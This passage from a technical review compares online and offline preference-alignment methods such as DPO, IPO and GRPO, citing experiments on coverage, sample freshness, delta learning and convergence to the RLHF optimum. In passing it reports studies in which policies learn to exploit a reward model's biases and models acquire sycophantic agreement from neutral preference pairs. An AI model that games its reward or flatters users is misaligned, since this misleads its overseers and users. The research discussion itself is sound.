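Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, plotted answer quality against KL divergence for online and offline training with the IPO loss. They relabelled four datasets using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters. They trained the offline policies directly on these labels. For online training, they trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same labels and used it to judge the policy's fresh answers.

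Online training gave better answers than offline training at the same KL divergence and reached higher peak performance on all four datasets. The experimenters had tried several settings for offline training and only one for online training, so better tuning of β probably wouldn't have closed the gap. They then tested five explanations for the gap.

One experiment tested whether online training does better than offline training because its answers are more varied. Every pair from an online run was saved and used to train a new policy offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, apart from hardware noise. When the same pairs were shuffled, the policy did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. Slight shuffling did no harm, so the answers needn't come from the latest policy.

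This result is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because IPO's optimum depends on which answers the policy is compared with, so shuffling also changes the target. When the test was repeated with a loss that fine-tunes the policy on only the better answer in each pair, shuffled data closely matched online training. With the IPO loss, policies of up to 11 billion parameters also benefited more from the shuffled data on two of three tasks. Coverage therefore probably explains more of the gap than the main test suggests.

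Poor answers in the original data might also have limited offline training. To test this, Tang and colleagues had the final online policies write both answers in every pair and the large preference model label them. Offline training on these much better answers barely improved on the starting model. The researchers consider this a failure of the theory, which they think predicts a policy better than the one that wrote the data. But DPO's derivation implies an improvement only over the reference policy, and only if the pairs cover that policy's answers, which these pairs didn't.

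Results from varying the source of each answer support this reading. Having the starting model write at least one answer in each pair helped most, while a large quality gap between the answers didn't help by itself.

The third explanation was that preference models judge answers better than policies do. The small preference model ordered pairs more accurately than an offline policy of the same size, whose accuracy peaked at about 70%. But among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to answer quality. The online policies wrote the best answers, yet their implicit rewards ranked the original pairs correctly only about half the time. A policy at the regularised optimum should rank most pairs as its preference model does, so online training improved the policies without bringing them to that optimum.

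The fourth test changed the loss so that training used only the better answers, and the gap remained on most tasks. The fifth test varied the model size, and the gap narrowed slowly as the policy grew.

### When good answers are rare

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when fresh answers are worth generating. They rewarded language models for answers of a particular length, so the true reward was known, and varied how stale the samples were when PPO used them.

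Fresher samples led to faster learning and a better result when the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the reference policy rarely gives. They made almost no difference when the reward favoured answers of average length, about 203 tokens. Fresher samples also helped in a third task, where the reward again favoured short answers but the preference data was unlike the reference policy's answers because 95% of it had been truncated.

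Online DPO did better than offline DPO and PPO on both short-answer tasks, and all the methods did about equally well on the remaining task. Tajwar and colleagues argue that fresh sampling provides coverage, while the DPO loss makes strong use of each pair by lowering the probability of the bad answer.

The pattern fits the theory of coverage. If the reference policy already gives the best answers often, pairs sampled from it will often include those answers. But length is an unusually easy reward to learn. A reward model can learn that shorter is better and apply the rule to answers shorter than any in its training data, which favours methods that use a reward model.

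Fresh sampling fails when good answers are too rare to appear in the sample. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts give it only an 8% chance of producing a correct answer to pair with an incorrect one. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems where the attempts were all right or all wrong, which removed roughly half of the math problems in each batch.

In Li's experiments, GRPO beat offline training at 1.5 billion parameters but not at 0.5 billion, where it also cost 46 times as much. The starting model's ability may also explain this difference, since Li suggests that only the larger model produced enough correct solutions to learn from. Iterative DPO's poor results on competitive programming could have a similar cause. Kim and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for online DPO also requires each batch to exceed a size that depends on how well the starting policy covers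 the good answers.

### How fresh the answers have to be

In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, the starting model generated the pairs for offline DPO, so the data came from the reference policy, as the standard recipe recommends. Offline DPO still did clearly worse than semi-online and online DPO. In the table, the NuminaMath scores are accuracy on math problems, and GPT-4o judged the open-ended answers.

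| Updates between refreshes | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (offline) | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| 100 | 39.3% | – | – |
| 10 | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| 5 | – | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| 1 (online) | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4 |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after each one. Training on open-ended instructions was too unstable at that interval, but the training set there had only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates meant about three passes over it. The drop on Arena-Hard when refreshing every 10 updates is hard to interpret, because with an older GPT-4 model as the judge, that run scored only 1.3 points below the run refreshed every 5.

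Adding an SFT term to the loss didn't help on mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the preferred answers' log-probabilities didn't fall much in these runs, so there was little likelihood displacement for the term to counteract.

However, new problems appeared. On mathematics, the policy's token choices became much less varied, which makes later samples less informative. With a fixed reference policy, answers sometimes became too short to be useful, so the main semi-online and online mathematics runs regularly replaced the reference with a newer copy of the policy. On open-ended instructions, answers grew longer because the reward model tended to score longer answers higher.

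Fresh sampling produces new answers only to the prompts in the training set. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on both chat and math prompts raised it to 57.3%.

Later studies suggest that the labeller determines how much fresh answers help. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) trained a model that predicts protein structures, using an exact score for each prediction. With 100 scored predictions, online and offline DPO did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO's predictions had an average similarity of 0.71 to the target structure, on a scale from 0 to 1, while offline DPO's stayed between 0.55 and 0.57.

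A less reliable labeller can reverse the result. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved a language model by about 0.6 points, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. The paper's explanation is that online training teaches the policy to exploit the biases of any separate reward model. That can't be a general rule, since Lanchantin and colleagues saw large gains with a separate reward model. How well the reward model scores the policy's new answers probably matters more than whether it is separate.

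*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) supports this. Its method uses a weaker model as the labeller and works better offline, where the answers resemble those the weaker model was trained to judge.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues think online training helps, even when the reward model learns only from the original pairs, because judging answers is easier than writing them. They sampled 25 answers per prompt, used such a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on these pairs with the DPO loss. This beat offline DPO with the same number of updates, and it also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO. Generating pairs for additional prompts nearly tripled the training set but hardly raised the win rate, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from the number of samples.

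Reward models also predicted held-out labels better than policies did. Removing the reference policy from the DPO loss reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

If the argument is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging an answer is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first asked for two-word summaries, which take little planning to choose, and online DPO raised the win rate by only about one percentage point. They then rewarded summaries for sharing words, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. A reward model would have to memorise those human-written summaries to judge well, and online DPO brought no improvement.

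Both results have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the original pairs cover the two-word summaries better. In the second test, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help, because it had no access to the human-written summaries.

Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of answers also matters. They replaced the preference data with pairs written by the starting model and labelled by GPT-4o. Training on more of the starting model's answers, labelled by the reward model, then gave about the same result as offline DPO. Online training helped only when it sampled from the policy that offline DPO had already improved. If learning from a simple reward model were enough, training on the starting model's answers should have helped too.

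Tang and colleagues' shuffled data raises a similar difficulty. It contained all the preference model's labels from the online run, but offline training on it with the IPO loss still did worse than the online run. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, offline DPO also did worse than online DPO, even though both used the same outside judges and so neither had to learn the reward from preference pairs.

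The simplicity argument explains well how a reward model can learn more from fixed labels than a policy does, but not why the policy must keep sampling. It also predicts that the reward model's advantage disappears with enough labels, but in Swamy and colleagues' experiments the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points for every amount of data they tried.

### Fixed pairs written by other models

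Fixed pairs from other models can still work well. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained Tülu 3, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, on pairs of answers from weaker models. Preferred answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model led to an average benchmark score 0.4 points higher than Tülu 3's own preference data did, even though the preferred answers in that data were much better. Preferred answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by 5.5 points, although that model is worse at such problems than Tülu 3.

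The paper's explanation is that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer. If the stronger writer checks its work more often, a DPO step can reinforce checking even in a model that already does it better than both writers. This works only if the model generalises the difference to its own answers, as in the earlier examples where answers share features.

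*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a DPO stage based on this idea. The developers paired answers that were no longer useful for supervised fine-tuning with worse ones. Training on these pairs improved the model's performance on a wide range of benchmarks.

These successes may not conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that contrast alone doesn't help, because the studies used different losses, models and tests. Answers from models of different ability also tend to be less alike, which should reduce displacement. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO made preferred answers more likely in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback, whose pairs often come from models of different ability. In a smaller model trained on other data, both preferred and rejected answers became less likely.

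The choice of models that write the answers still matters, even when the answers in a pair contrast. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on data in which the same two models wrote every pair. Across five such datasets, the average gain on seven benchmarks was 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 for an existing, more varied mixture.

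The model can also learn unintended traits from the pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up a tendency to agree with users from pairs with neutral content. DPO reinforces any difference between the two writers that appears consistently in the pairs, even one unrelated to quality.

Delta learning shows that DPO can be useful without fresh answers, but it gives little evidence about whether DPO matches RLHF. In each pair, the stronger model's answer is labeled as preferred. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same pairs.

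### Does online DPO reach the RLHF optimum?

Fresh sampling makes training more likely to correct an overrated answer, but whether the policy settles at the RLHF optimum also depends on how the developer turns scores into labels. In the earlier two-answer example, A's reward is 1.39 above B's, and the RLHF optimum gives A 80% of the time. If the developer drew each label at random, with an 80% chance of A winning, the expected DPO gradient at this optimum would be zero and training could settle there.

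The usual procedure instead always labels the higher-scoring answer as preferred. As with any one-sided labels, training then pushes A's probability past 80% and towards 100%. Fresh sampling only slows this drift, because fewer pairs contain both answers as A becomes more likely. When A's probability is 99%, only 2% of pairs sampled at random contain both. Choosing the best and worst of 16 answers raises this to 15%. A reward gap of 0.01 would produce the same labels as a gap of 10, whereas PPO uses the actual scores.

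Random labels would fix this, and so would Fisch and colleagues' distillation loss, which fits the difference between the two scores. The reference policy must also stay fixed. It moved in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, so the final policy could drift much further than it would with a fixed reference at β = 0.1. Their GRPO runs used a fixed reference but set β to 0.001. The similar benchmark results therefore don't show that online DPO and GRPO produced the same policy.

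Online DPO can match RLHF with the same reward model if the labels are random, the reference is fixed and the policy class contains the optimum. Shi and colleagues found that fresh sampling may not close the gap if the policy class is too small. Even if online DPO matched RLHF perfectly, it would still reproduce the reward model's mistakes. Having people label the fresh answers could correct some of these mistakes, but a fair comparison would require giving two-stage RLHF the same new labels.
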